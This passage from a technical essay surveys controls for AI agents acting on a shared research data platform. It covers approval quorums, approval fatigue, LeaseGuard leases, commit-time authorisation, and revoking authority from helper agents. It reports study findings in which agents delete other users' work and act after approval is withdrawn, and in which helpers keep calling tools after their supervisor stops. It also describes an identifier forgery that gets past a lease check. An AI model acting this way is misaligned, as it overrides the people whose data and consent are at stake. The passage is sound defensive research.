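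None of these studies asked models to approve actions, so the exact figures may not apply to deletion requests. The results are still a good reason not to count two model reviewers as two principals, however they are labeled.

People's errors were less alike. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human annotators would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. On the platform, the bigger advantage of human approvers is that they know different things. Two careful people in A may both see that nobody has opened a directory for eight months and conclude that it is abandoned, while anyone in B knows about the paper under review.

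### When an agent should ask

Pochampally's DelegationBench tests whether models can decide which actions need approval. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The benchmark includes 48 matched pairs whose two scenarios are meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, a user wants generated files cleaned out of a Downloads folder. The proposed action in one scenario is to move a thumbnail to the Trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, and in the other it is to delete the thumbnail permanently.

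Models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible, depending on the model. Changing the instruction so that it no longer requested the action had the largest effect, a fall of 78 to 100 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs on reversibility and stakes also differed in some other way.

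Models take reversibility into account, but they often act when people would not. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 54.8% of cases where at least two of the three human annotators would have held back, and the lowest figure for any model was 20.2%. The annotators were computer science students who agreed with each other only moderately, so some of these cases are debatable. Asking the same question in equivalent ways also changed how often a model chose to act, by as much as 52.5 points.

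Pochampally also tracked what agents did after they asked a question and received the same reply each time, "Yes, go ahead with that action." Agents took the action after 117 of the 120 questions that a yes fully answered. They did so after only about 61% of the other 107, which offered alternatives, asked about timing or mixed in a request for information. An approval request should therefore describe one exact action and ask for a yes or no.

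In every scenario, the agent could consult only its user. The storage service can instead request the owner's approval when a deletion is permanent and the files belong to another group.

### How people answer

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked only 59.6% of those overreaching actions, and 12 of 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

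Another group answered only the ten requests that a reviewing model had flagged. These included all seven unrequested actions, yet people approved 46% of them. Answering fewer questions didn't make people stricter, at least in a session of about 11 minutes. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, so people probably approved some actions because they liked the idea.

A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked the least, about 40% of the unrequested actions, mostly because people said yes when asked. Yan had assigned some of its members after random assignment ended, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. But B should still note that, unlike "never until the paper is out", "ask me first" leaves the decision about its measurements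 for later.

Fatigue matters more over longer periods. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, uses the term *approval fatigue* for what happens when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports a test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) placed among Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. They caught roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands, at a steady rate. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it cited its comparison of the two when it made automatic review the default, but the gap is very large.

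*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had switched on automatic approval.

People do pay more attention to some requests than others. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Claude Code users approve almost every permission prompt, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, according to Hyrax. A plan is longer than a prompt, but it arrives less often and shows what the agent is trying to achieve.

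The platform should therefore ask B rarely, and about a whole operation at once. If A needs the space that B's measurements occupy, B should get one request covering all 12 terabytes, not one for each file. A reviewing model can check the request first and flag anything odd, such as the lack of a second copy, as long as its approval doesn't count towards the quorum.

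## Protecting resources that are already in use

B's approvers can take a day to decide on a deletion that can wait, but they can't help at two in the morning when A's agent immediately wants disk space that B's nightly job is using.

Suppose all three nightly jobs keep their temporary files in a common scratch area. Any group may delete files there, because crashed jobs leave behind files that somebody has to clear. A's agent has deleted 6 terabytes of A's intermediate results, which left 10 terabytes free, just enough for the new dataset. Then B's job started and took 1 terabyte. A's agent now proposes to delete B's temporary files.

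A policy check would allow the deletion, since A has the right to clear the scratch area. The deletion would be useful housekeeping if B's job had crashed, but the job is still running and would fail. The right to run an operation doesn't determine whether one task may displace another. To decide that, the platform needs information about who is currently using the space.

### Locks, quotas and leases

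A *lock* lets only one user access a resource at a time. Many locks restrain only the programs that ask for them. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a Google service whose locks conflict only with other attempts to take the same lock, so a program that never asks can still change the file. Google's engineers decided against stricter locks, partly because administrators sometimes needed to access locked files. Such locks work if every programmer remembers to check them, but agents are less dependable. *AgentRoom* (2026) describes a shared workspace that rejects an agent's claim to a file if another agent already holds it. However, the instruction to claim files before writing appears only in the prompt, and agents typically departed from the procedure when a teammate stalled. They still did better than agents with no coordination.

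A *quota* divides capacity. If the platform reserves 3 terabytes for the nightly jobs, A's dataset can never use that space, even though it is empty for most of the day. A quota can't divide a network port. It also doesn't record which files in the scratch area are in use, so it wouldn't stop the agent from deleting B's files.

A *lease* records whose claim is current. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defined it as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. Gray and Cheriton devised it for workstations that keep copies of files from a central server. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, the server doesn't let anyone change the file without that workstation's approval. The workstation can renew the lease before it expires. If the workstation crashes, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows changes again, whereas a permanent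 claim would block them until someone intervened.

A short lease frees the resource sooner after a crash but needs more renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's analysis, 10-second leases kept the server's total load within 5% of its load under permanent leases.

### How LeaseGuard decides

*LeaseGuard* applies leases to agents. Each lease names the resource, the incumbent task and its principal, and an expiry time. It also specifies how to check that the incumbent is healthy, what other uses the incumbent can tolerate, and whether displacing it needs explicit permission. A *broker*, which is ordinary software with no language model in it, examines every action before it runs:

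1. It works out which resource the action would really affect, following links and other aliases. If it can't tell, it refuses.
2. It looks for active leases on that resource. If there are none, or if they all belong to the requesting task, the action goes ahead.
3. It checks the incumbent's health. A crashed incumbent loses its protection.
4. It classifies the effect on the incumbent, for example as harmless, degrading or destructive.
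5. It allows harmless actions and puts a limit on degrading ones where a safe limit exists. A destructive action needs a one-time override. Without one, the broker offers an alternative, tells the agent to wait, or reports that an override is necessary.

The broker is meant to guarantee the following condition:

Admit(*a*, *s*, *ℓ*) ∧ Active(*ℓ*, *s*) ∧ *H*(*s*) ∧ Foreign(*a*, *ℓ*) ∧ ¬Override(*a*, *ℓ*) ⟹ *H*(Exec(*a*, *s*))

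Here *a* is the action, *s* is the current state of the system, *ℓ* is the lease, and Exec(*a*, *s*) is the state after the action. *H* is true when the incumbent is healthy. If the incumbent is healthy and nobody has issued an override, any action the broker admits from a task that doesn't own an active lease must leave the incumbent healthy.

For the deletion in the scratch area, B's lease is active, B's job is healthy, the request comes from A, and there is no override. Deleting the temporary files would make *H* false, so the broker can't admit the request. It could suggest deleting more of A's intermediate results, of which 5 terabytes remain, or waiting until B's job finishes. If the agent had started a large copy that slowed B's job down, the broker could have let the copy continue at a lower speed.

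The condition protects only tasks that are already running. If the agent waits for B's job to finish and then loads the dataset, it fills the volume, and any job that starts later will fail. Jobs that haven't started hold no leases, so the platform still needs the 3-terabyte quota. B's old measurements aren't part of a running task either, so ownership rules have to protect them. If a lease protected them instead, B could lose them the first time it forgot to renew.

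An *override* is a token that permits one deliberate displacement. It is tied to a principal, a task, an operation, a resource and a lease, and it expires soon. *LeaseGuard* lets authenticated operators issue overrides, but not the model. On a platform with several principals, if an administrator in A can issue overrides, B's lease protects B only for as long as A chooses. The platform should accept an override against B's job only from B, or from a quorum that the groups agreed on beforehand. The prototype keeps its list of used tokens only in memory, and *LeaseGuard* doesn't test whether a token can be used again after a restart.

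### The test

The designers wrote 60 conflict scenarios, based on the five kinds of conflict in *ClashBench*, and paired each with a version that had no conflict. Two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Granite 3.3 2B, chose an action and a target from a fixed list. The researchers compared five conditions:

- no guard
- a prompt telling the model to preserve existing tasks
- a deny-list that blocks certain operations by name
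- a lock that admits one request at a time to each resource
- LeaseGuard

These are the results for both models together, in the scenarios with a conflict:

| Condition | Incumbent displaced without authority | Requested task completed | Task completed and incumbent intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| Prompt | 73.3% | 95.0% | 21.7% |
| Deny-list | 0% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
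| Lock | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| LeaseGuard | 0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The lock did no better than no guard because it controlled only the order of requests, so a destructive request still went through when its turn came. The lock was weak because the incumbent never held it. A lock that the incumbent held throughout its run, and that the storage service enforced, would have kept the agent out. But such a lock already records an owner, and without an expiry time it would keep blocking everyone after a crash.

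The deny-list protected every incumbent, but mostly by stopping the requested work. It blocked operations such as deletion whether or not anybody was using the target. It produced exactly as many good outcomes as having no guard, because the tasks it kept from breaking an incumbent were left undone.

The task completion rate was only 3.3 percentage points lower with LeaseGuard than with the prompt, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 9.2 points to a gain of 2.5. In the scenarios where a quota had run out, as in A's situation, LeaseGuard produced a good outcome in 91.7% of runs and the prompt in none. The broker took less than a tenth of a millisecond per decision on average, though offering an alternative meant waiting for the model to choose again.

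The figure of zero for displacement should hold for stronger models too, because the broker doesn't rely on the model's judgement. The other figures are less likely to carry over, because the models were tiny by current standards and a prompt has far more effect on some stronger ones, such as Claude Sonnet 5 in *ClashBench*. The high completion rate also depends on alternatives being available. In 73 of the 120 conflict runs, the model finished the task by taking an alternative that the broker had offered. In a separate test without alternatives, the incumbent survived and the task stayed unfinished.

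None of the scenarios had more than one active lease on a resource, so the test did not cover three nightly jobs sharing one volume. A copying speed that B's job can tolerate might be too fast for B's and C's jobs together.

### When the lease is wrong

The first version of LeaseGuard compared the requester's task identifier with the one on the lease but ignored the principal. An agent that supplied the incumbent's identifier therefore passed as the owner and could destroy the incumbent's work. On the platform, A's agent could do this by copying the identifier of B's job from a list of running processes. The second version also checks the principal, and it rejected the same forgery. The researchers then reran all their tests on it. The fix works only if the login system supplies the principal's identity and the agent cannot edit it.

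In the second version, a healthy task that misses a renewal still loses its lease, and the broker then lets other tasks destroy its work. B's job might miss a renewal because it is busy with a long database write, so an expired lease is only weak evidence that a task has stopped. *LeaseGuard* suggests more reliable renewal, a grace period that takes the task's health into account, or a trusted supervisor that can confirm that the task is still running.

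Google's Chubby already used delays of this kind. When a lock's holder goes silent, the service can wait up to a minute before letting others claim the lock. Burrows explains that the limit stops a faulty program from tying up a resource indefinitely. A minute would be too short for a job that is silent for twenty minutes. The platform could instead check the job's health once more before giving its space away, though it would then wait longer for a frozen job that still looks healthy.

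A task can also keep running after losing its lease. Kleppmann (2016) points out that a program may pause for several minutes, long enough for its lease to expire, and then continue as if nothing had happened. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't solve this, because the pause can come between the check and the write. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that expiry also doesn't recall a request that is already on its way. In Chubby, a lock's holder can attach the lock's current generation number to its requests, and a storage server that checks the number can reject requests from an earlier holder.

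### Hoarding

An agent that can renew a lease forever effectively owns the resource. B's agent might lease 10 terabytes in case it needs them next week and renew the lease every minute. The broker would then protect the empty space just as it protects a running job. Gray and Cheriton noticed a mild form of this problem, in which a workstation that renews its leases in advance keeps doing so while idle and gets in the way of others without using the files.

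One remedy is to fix the maximum time a lease can last. *LADS* (2026) describes leases on memory in servers that run language models. Each lease's deadline is the time of the grant plus the lease's length, and a later grant can't move it. A new lease must also keep total leased memory within a cap. Deadlines suit this setting because losing a lease there probably only means repeating some computation. But a nightly job that loses its disk space after five hours of a six-hour run has to start again.

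Another remedy is to charge for time. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes this for permissions. An agent has a budget that refills steadily, pays for every minute it holds extra permissions, and can stop paying by giving them up. If the budget reaches zero, the agent loses all the extras. Leaving aside additions that the owner approves, this sets a limit on what the agent can hold over a period of length *T*:

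∫ *e* d*t* ≤ *b* + *rT*,

where *e* is the amount held at each moment, *b* the budget at the start and *r* the refill rate. Nobody has tested the proposal, but the arithmetic works equally well for disk space. Suppose each group has a budget of 24 terabyte-hours that refills by half a terabyte-hour every hour. A job that holds 1 terabyte for six hours uses 6 and gets 3 back. A group that sits on 10 terabytes runs out in about two and a half hours.

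Taking the space away at that point could still break a healthy task, which is the harm leases are supposed to prevent. A gentler rule would let holders renew freely until somebody else needs the resource. Gray and Cheriton's server similarly granted no new leases on a file while a change to it was pending. The platform could warn B that A is waiting, let the running job finish, and refuse to renew the lease on the unused space.

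The groups should agree beforehand on a test of whether space is in use, because an agent may guess wrongly, like the one in *ClashBench* that shut down a working server. The platform should also restrict who can take a lease. Chubby lets a program lock a file only if it may write to that file, so that programs with only read access can't hold up writers. Under the same rule, C could read B's files but couldn't reserve them.

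### Putting actions in order

Much of the 2026 research on agents that share resources addresses a different problem, which database engineers call a *lost update*. Suppose A's agent copies the results table, spends twenty minutes compacting the copy, and writes it back. Any rows that C's job added in the meantime disappear. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures that look like poor communication between agents are really concurrency errors of this sort. Agents are especially prone to them because a model may take minutes to act on something it has read. *S-Bus* (2026) describes software that uses the requests it can observe to work out what each agent has read, so that it can catch a second write based on the same old version.

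Locks can prevent lost updates too, but they are slow when each agent holds its lock while it reasons. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on ten workloads in which agents interfered with each other. Without coordination, only 13% of trials succeeded. With locks, the agents got stuck waiting for each other an average of 0.81 times per trial and finished barely sooner than if they had worked one after another. Lyu and colleagues instead fix the agents' order at the start and let them all work at once. If an agent earlier in the order changes something that a later one has read, the later one is notified and repairs the affected part of its work. This was 1.4 times as fast as working in turn and almost as accurate.

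Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, is less pessimistic about locks. Locks increased token use by a factor of at most 1.6 to 2.3, depending on the model, well below the factor of ten that Khan says people commonly assume. Khan still recommends a different method, in which agents work without locks and check before each write whether the data they read has changed. Khan's result on locks is compatible with the more pessimistic one, because Khan's concerns the amount of computation and the other concerns time.

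These methods all determine the order in which actions take effect, but not which principal may displace another's work. If A's agent stops C's job, a system that orders actions can place the stop command after the job's last completed write. The data will be consistent, but C will still have no results. LeaseGuard has the opposite gap. If C's job has added its rows and finished by the time A's agent writes back the compacted table, no lease is active, so the broker will not block the write even if it overwrites C's rows.

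## Checking that an approval still holds when the action takes effect

Approvals go out of date just as data does, but a check for changed data doesn't catch this. Suppose a journal accepts B's paper, and B agrees that A's agent may delete the old measurements:

| Time | Event | B's approval | Version of B's directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | B signs the approval | Valid | 7 |
| 14:05 | The storage service checks the approval and puts the deletion in a queue | Valid | 7 |
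| 14:20 | The journal asks for the raw data, and B withdraws its approval | Withdrawn | 7 |
| 14:30 | The service confirms that the directory is still at version 7 and deletes it | Withdrawn | 7 |

Both checks were correct. The service checked the approval at 14:05 but didn't use it until 14:30, and B changed its mind in between. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. Agents are prone to it because they may read an approval and then spend a long time planning, testing and delegating before they act.

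The remedy is to check the approval at the *commit point*, the last moment when the system can still prevent an action's lasting effect. Erasing 12 terabytes takes time, but the storage service can remove the directory's entry in one step and reclaim the space afterwards, so the deletion has a single commit point. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) sets out what a check at that point must cover and calls it *commit-time authorisation*.

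### Five kinds of evidence

| Kind | What must be true at the commit point | Example on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to approve this exact action has approved it and has not withdrawn the approval | B's signed approval |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | The directory is still at version 7 |
| Dependency | Whatever had to finish first has finished | B has exported the tables for its paper |
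| Binding | The action about to run is the approved one | The request would delete `/groups/B/raw` and nothing else |
| Eligibility | The route by which the request arrived is still open | A has not cancelled the clean-up |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. Whoever writes the policy decides which of the other three apply. B supplies the grant, the storage service reports the version, and A's scheduler reports whether the clean-up is still planned. Each source signs its own statement, and trusted software collects the statements directly from the sources. The agent can name the approval it relies on, but it can't write or alter any of the evidence.

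The choice of premise affects whether legitimate actions are refused. In one set of tests, Santos-Grueiro tied approvals either to facts about the action's own target or to a counter for the whole service. While unrelated things were changing, the target check allowed all nine legitimate actions and the counter check refused all nine. On the platform, an approval tied to the version of the whole storage volume would lapse whenever any group wrote a file.

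A *justification* is one set of evidence that belongs together. The action may go ahead if

∃*J* ∀*k*: *J* contains valid evidence of kind *k*,

where *J* stands for any of the justifications on offer and *k* for any kind of evidence the policy requires. One complete justification is enough, even if others have lapsed.

If two of B's three approvers have signed and one withdraws, the deletion still goes ahead because the other's approval is still complete. B might not want that. To let any one approver stop the deletion, the platform would have to treat a withdrawal as a prohibition by the whole group.

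### Why the evidence has to belong together

A simpler check would look for some valid evidence of each kind, wherever it came from, but this is unsafe. In symbols, it swaps ∃*J* and ∀*k*. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent tries to change a support ticket. The ticket's owner gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, making it version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for the new version and later withdraws it, but never withdraws approval 3.

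| | Is the approval live? | Is its version current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes |
| Each item checked separately | Yes, from approval 3 | Yes, from approval 4 |

The item-by-item check passes even though no one's current approval covers version 8. All the evidence is genuine and current, but the error comes from combining the two halves.

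The same thing could happen to B. After B approves the deletion, a student adds new recordings to the directory. B approves the deletion again, then realises that the recordings are irreplaceable and withdraws the second approval without remembering the first. A check that combined the two approvals would allow the recordings to be deleted.

Commit-time authorisation prevents this by requiring every signed statement to name the justification it belongs to, and rejecting any set of statements that name different ones. This works only if the sources never reuse an identifier and accurately record which version each approval was for. A platform can also put the version inside the approval, as B's approvers do when they sign a description that lists the version of every file. The storage service then has no separate version statement that could be matched with the wrong approval, though it still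 has to check whether B has withdrawn.

Santos-Grueiro found this kind of mixing only in constructed cases, so it is more a risk in designing new systems than a known cause of past incidents.

### When approvals and files are in different systems

If the storage service keeps approvals in the same database as its list of files, it can lock both, check the approval and delete the directory in one transaction. If a separate service keeps the approvals, the gap returns, because B may withdraw while the answer "still valid" is on its way. Santos-Grueiro closes most of the gap with a *reservation*:

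1. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation. This names the approval, the exact action, the version of the resource, an expiry time and a random number that works only once.
2. The storage service checks that the reservation has not expired, that it matches the request and the current version, and that nobody has used its number before.
3. In a single transaction, the storage service marks the number as used and removes the directory.

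If B withdraws approval between the first and last steps, the deletion can still go through, but only within *τ* + 2*ε* after the reservation is issued, where *τ* is the reservation's lifetime and *ε* is the largest error in either service's clock. Closing this gap would require reservations that B can cancel, or a transaction that spans both services.

Shorter reservations limit the delay but expire unused more often. In tests on cloud machines, 16 programs each asked at the same moment to change a different resource. About 96% of the requests finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, and at least 99.7% finished within a 300-millisecond one. When all 16 tried to change the same resource, only one succeeded, because its write changed the version and made the other reservations useless. A one-second reservation would probably be long enough for the data platform, and B can accept a withdrawal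 that takes a second to take effect.

### Approvals that did not cover the action

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about since-fixed faults in three agent products (OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code). In five, an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed. For example, an OpenClaw user could approve running a script, and the approval still worked after someone rewrote the script. In another case, an approval still worked after someone redirected the symbolic link used as the working directory.

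In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something that the approval didn't cover. Cursor's approval dialog left out some of the arguments of the command it displayed. Claude Code could install the latest code from a branch instead of the plugin version the user had approved, if the branch's name matched that version's identifier. Rechecking whether an approval is still live would not have caught these faults. Preventing them requires the binding check and, in several cases, a fuller description of what the user is approving. Since 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, we can't infer from them how common such faults are across products.

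Ordinary test scores can hide the problem. Santos-Grueiro ran three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and withdrew the customer's permission just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models made the unauthorised change in all three of their runs, yet received full marks because the benchmark scores only the final state of the database.

### Telling the agent about a withdrawal

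An agent might stop by itself if it knew that its approval no longer held. The same five models did 18 tasks on small test services, with a prompt that allowed changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority, on services that did not check the approval at the commit point.

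| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's safeguards against cyber misuse refused the rest.

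The first column covers the 36 runs without a signal. In 22 of them, the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, it could have found the change by rereading the record, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9.

Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in only 12, so it makes sense to notify agents when an approval is withdrawn rather than wait for them to check. When Qwen failed despite a notice, it was mostly because it had sent the change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could arrive.

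Better models will presumably do better on all of this, but no model can respond when an approval is withdrawn after the model's last check. This can happen in LangChain, a framework for building agents. When its approval feature is on, the agent proposes a change, the program pauses until a person approves it, and the change then runs without another check or another turn for the model. In 23 runs in which the owner changed something during the pause, LangChain applied all 28 proposed changes without authority. With a commit-time check added, the system refused all 28 in the matching runs.

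One of the LangChain cases involved no outside interference. A person approved two changes to the same ticket at version 7, and the first change moved the ticket to version 8. LangChain still applied the second change with all five models. The commit-time check blocked it, which is correct if the approval depended on the version but inconvenient if the person meant to approve both changes. A platform that lets people approve several changes together should record them as one action.

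### What agents do after a refusal

A refusal is more useful if the agent has a permitted alternative. In another experiment, agents running in OpenHands, an open-source coding system, fixed old bugs in a Python library and then published the result. The owner withdrew permission to publish to production after the agents had read it. Under the release instructions, the agents were then supposed to publish to a staging area, which had its own approval.

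GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had four runs each. When the publishing service checked only that the code repository had not changed, all 12 runs ended in an unauthorised release of code that passed its tests. When the service also checked the approval at the commit point, it refused all 12 releases to production. The agents then published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in the other. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence either way.

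The zeros for protected services follow from the design, because the service and the experimenter's scoring apply the same rule. The timing results are more informative. Santos-Grueiro compared the prototype, CommitGate, with a simpler program that used the same reservations. CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check and, on average, less than 1 millisecond to a complete operation of 47 to 57 milliseconds. Neither delay would be noticeable in a clean-up that takes minutes.

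### What the proofs cover

Santos-Grueiro also proved the main guarantees in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In the model:

- The check accepts an action only if one complete justification supports it at that instant.
- Every action in a sequence satisfies this rule, even if people withdraw approvals and change files between actions.
- A reservation works once, and only for the exact action it names.
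- If the policy requires a premise, any accepted justification contains a live approval given for the current version.

The guarantee for sequences assumes that every protected action goes through the check, and that the check and the write happen in one indivisible step. The last guarantee also needs sources that sign truthfully and never reuse an identifier. The time limit on reservations depends on accurate clocks. None of the proofs shows that the Python programs match the model or recover correctly from a crash.

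Complete mediation is the assumption most likely to fail on the platform, for example if the nightly clean-up can delete files without being checked. The policy also has to list every fact an approval depends on. If B's approval depended on the journal's decision and nobody recorded that as a premise, the check can't take it into account.

### Helpers that keep going

When B withdraws approval, the withdrawal must also stop any helpers that A's agent is using. If the storage service checks B's approval before every deletion, a helper can keep sending requests but can't delete anything. Withdrawal is harder to enforce when a service accepts a token without any further check. This can happen with attenuated tokens, which carry reduced permissions and which one agent can pass to another without contacting a server. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes withdrawal along such a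 chain as a largely unsolved problem.

Helpers can also keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes an experiment in which five helpers held ordinary OAuth tokens that lasted an hour. After the operator shut down their supervisor, the helpers made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds before the measurement ended, and their tokens would have worked for almost another hour.

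Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend that a supervisor shut down its helpers when it is shut down itself, that every helper have a time limit, and that the platform cap how many helpers can run. The time limit matters because a supervisor that has crashed can't shut down its helpers. They add that withdrawing approval in the middle of a long task must interrupt the task, since a check at the start would miss the withdrawal.

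Deochake proposes a *heartbeat*, a short message that the supervisor signs every 10 seconds. A helper has to attach a recent heartbeat to each request, and services reject any that is more than 30 seconds old. Once the supervisor stops, its helpers lose access within

*W* + *Δ* + *ε*,

where *W* is the maximum age of a heartbeat, *Δ* the interval between heartbeats and *ε* the clock error. With these settings and accurate clocks, that is 40 seconds. In the experiment, which used shorter settings, the helpers made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. The services need no network connection to check a heartbeat, only a clock and the supervisor's public key.

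A heartbeat shows only that the supervisor is still running. If B withdraws its approval while A's agent is working normally, the heartbeats continue, so the platform also needs the commit-time check. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) covers a related case in which a helper's credential is still valid but something has gone wrong with an agent or person above it. It separates the maximum permissions a helper can ever have from those it has now, so that a system can reduce the current permissions without waiting for anyone to revoke the credential.

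### Work already in the queue

Stopping the agents may still not stop the work. A's agent could have scheduled a deletion for midnight, and the scheduler will run it even if the agent, its helpers and their tokens are all gone. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that such work can still run after a cancellation is confirmed, a process finishes or a token is revoked.

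In this protocol, the authority behind the task has a number. To withdraw the authority, an operator retires its number, which prevents anyone from issuing new credentials under it. Each service that can carry out an action then sets up a *fence*, after which it refuses any request under the retired number. The services also account for every action they accepted before the fence and every message still travelling between them. The operator is then told that the authority is finished, that it is not finished, or that the evidence is incomplete. If a service doesn't respond, the evidence remains incomplete, however long the operator waits.

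In a small set of tests, cancelling the task or retiring the number did not stop an action already scheduled, but adding the fence did. The protocol doesn't undo anything that a service accepted before its fence.

### Which helpers should lose their authority

Several principals may use the same helper. Suppose A and B have both authorised a program that indexes files, and A withdraws. Cancelling the program and everything below it would interrupt B's work. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a more exact rule. Let *G* be the network of delegations, *e* the delegation that someone withdraws, and reach(*G*) the set of agents connected to an original source of authority. The agents that should lose their authority are

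reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

which means those that had a connection before and have none afterwards. The indexing program keeps its connection through B. If A and B withdraw together, a system has to remove both delegations before working out the result. Handling them one at a time, each against the original network, would find that the program always has the other connection and leave it running.

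The paper also describes the opposite mistake, in which an organisation cancels only the helpers on its own list and misses one that another company runs. Of its 25 test workflows, 13 had helpers with more than one source of authority and 8 had helpers that were shared across organisations. These were sample workflows, so the proportions may differ in real use.

The rule treats each source of authority as sufficient by itself. That would be wrong for the calibration file that A and B own jointly, where losing either owner's consent should stop a deletion. Even for the indexing program, keeping its connection through B shouldn't let it keep using A's permissions. Zhu and Wang's protocol requires a new decision that the remaining work is authorised without A.

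### Expiry or active withdrawal

A platform can let credentials expire quickly or revoke them. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares four methods by how many actions an agent can still take after a revocation. In the table, *v* is the number of actions per time step. The fast case is one agent taking 100 actions per step, and the slow case is ten agents that each act in about half the steps.

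| Method | Most actions after withdrawal | Fast case | Slow case | If the authorising service is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | *v* × lifetime | 6,000 | 29.9 | The credential works until it expires, and then all work stops |
| Notice sent to every holder | *v* × network delay | 500 | 14.9 | Holders that miss the notice carry on |
| Regular checks with the service | *v* × (network delay + time between checks) | 2,400 | 35.3 | The agent has to stop or continue unchecked |
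| Limited number of uses, *n* | *n* | 50 | 32.3 | The remaining uses still work, and then all work stops |

These are simulations, and the results in the fast case follow directly from the settings, but they show why a lifetime that is harmless for a person can be far too long for an agent. Limiting the number of uses works by far the best for a fast agent but has no advantage for slow ones. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so ten helpers with 50 uses each have 500 between them. A single use is enough to delete B's measurements, because the limit restricts how many actions an agent takes and not how bad they are, as Parakhin acknowledges.

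Short lifetimes add ongoing overhead even when nothing goes wrong. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) discusses tokens that agents have to refresh about every five minutes. It generally favors checking each token online, on the grounds that a network is nearly always available and the extra delay is acceptable.

When the network fails, every method has to favour either safety or availability. Heartbeats favour safety, because helpers stop working within 40 seconds of losing contact with their supervisor, even if it is healthy. Occasional missed heartbeats do little harm; in Deochake's simulation, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests when one heartbeat in ten went missing. But if A's agent were offline for ten minutes, all its helpers would be idle for most of that time.

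The right choice depends on the action. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes that each delegation record the longest acceptable delay before a withdrawal takes effect, and that high-risk powers use short-lived grants and online checks. For deleting B's measurements, the acceptable delay is close to zero, so the storage service should refuse whenever it can't confirm B's approval, even if A has to wait for an outage to end. A's nightly job, which reads A's own files, can safely use a credential that lasts until morning, because letting it finish during an outage would do less harm than stopping it halfway.

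## Making destructive actions reversible

An approval valid at the commit point can still be a mistake. B might approve the deletion of its old measurements and discover a week later that its second copy is corrupt. If the platform can restore the directory, B loses an afternoon rather than the measurements.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The principal that wants to restore that state must already be able to do so without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it.

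The table lists the main recovery methods in the order in which they act.

| Method | What the system stores | Who can trigger recovery | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | The proposed change, apart from the shared copy | Whoever reviews the change, by discarding it | Until someone applies the change |
| Transaction | The old values, or a log of them | The database, or the program that opened the transaction | Until the transaction commits |
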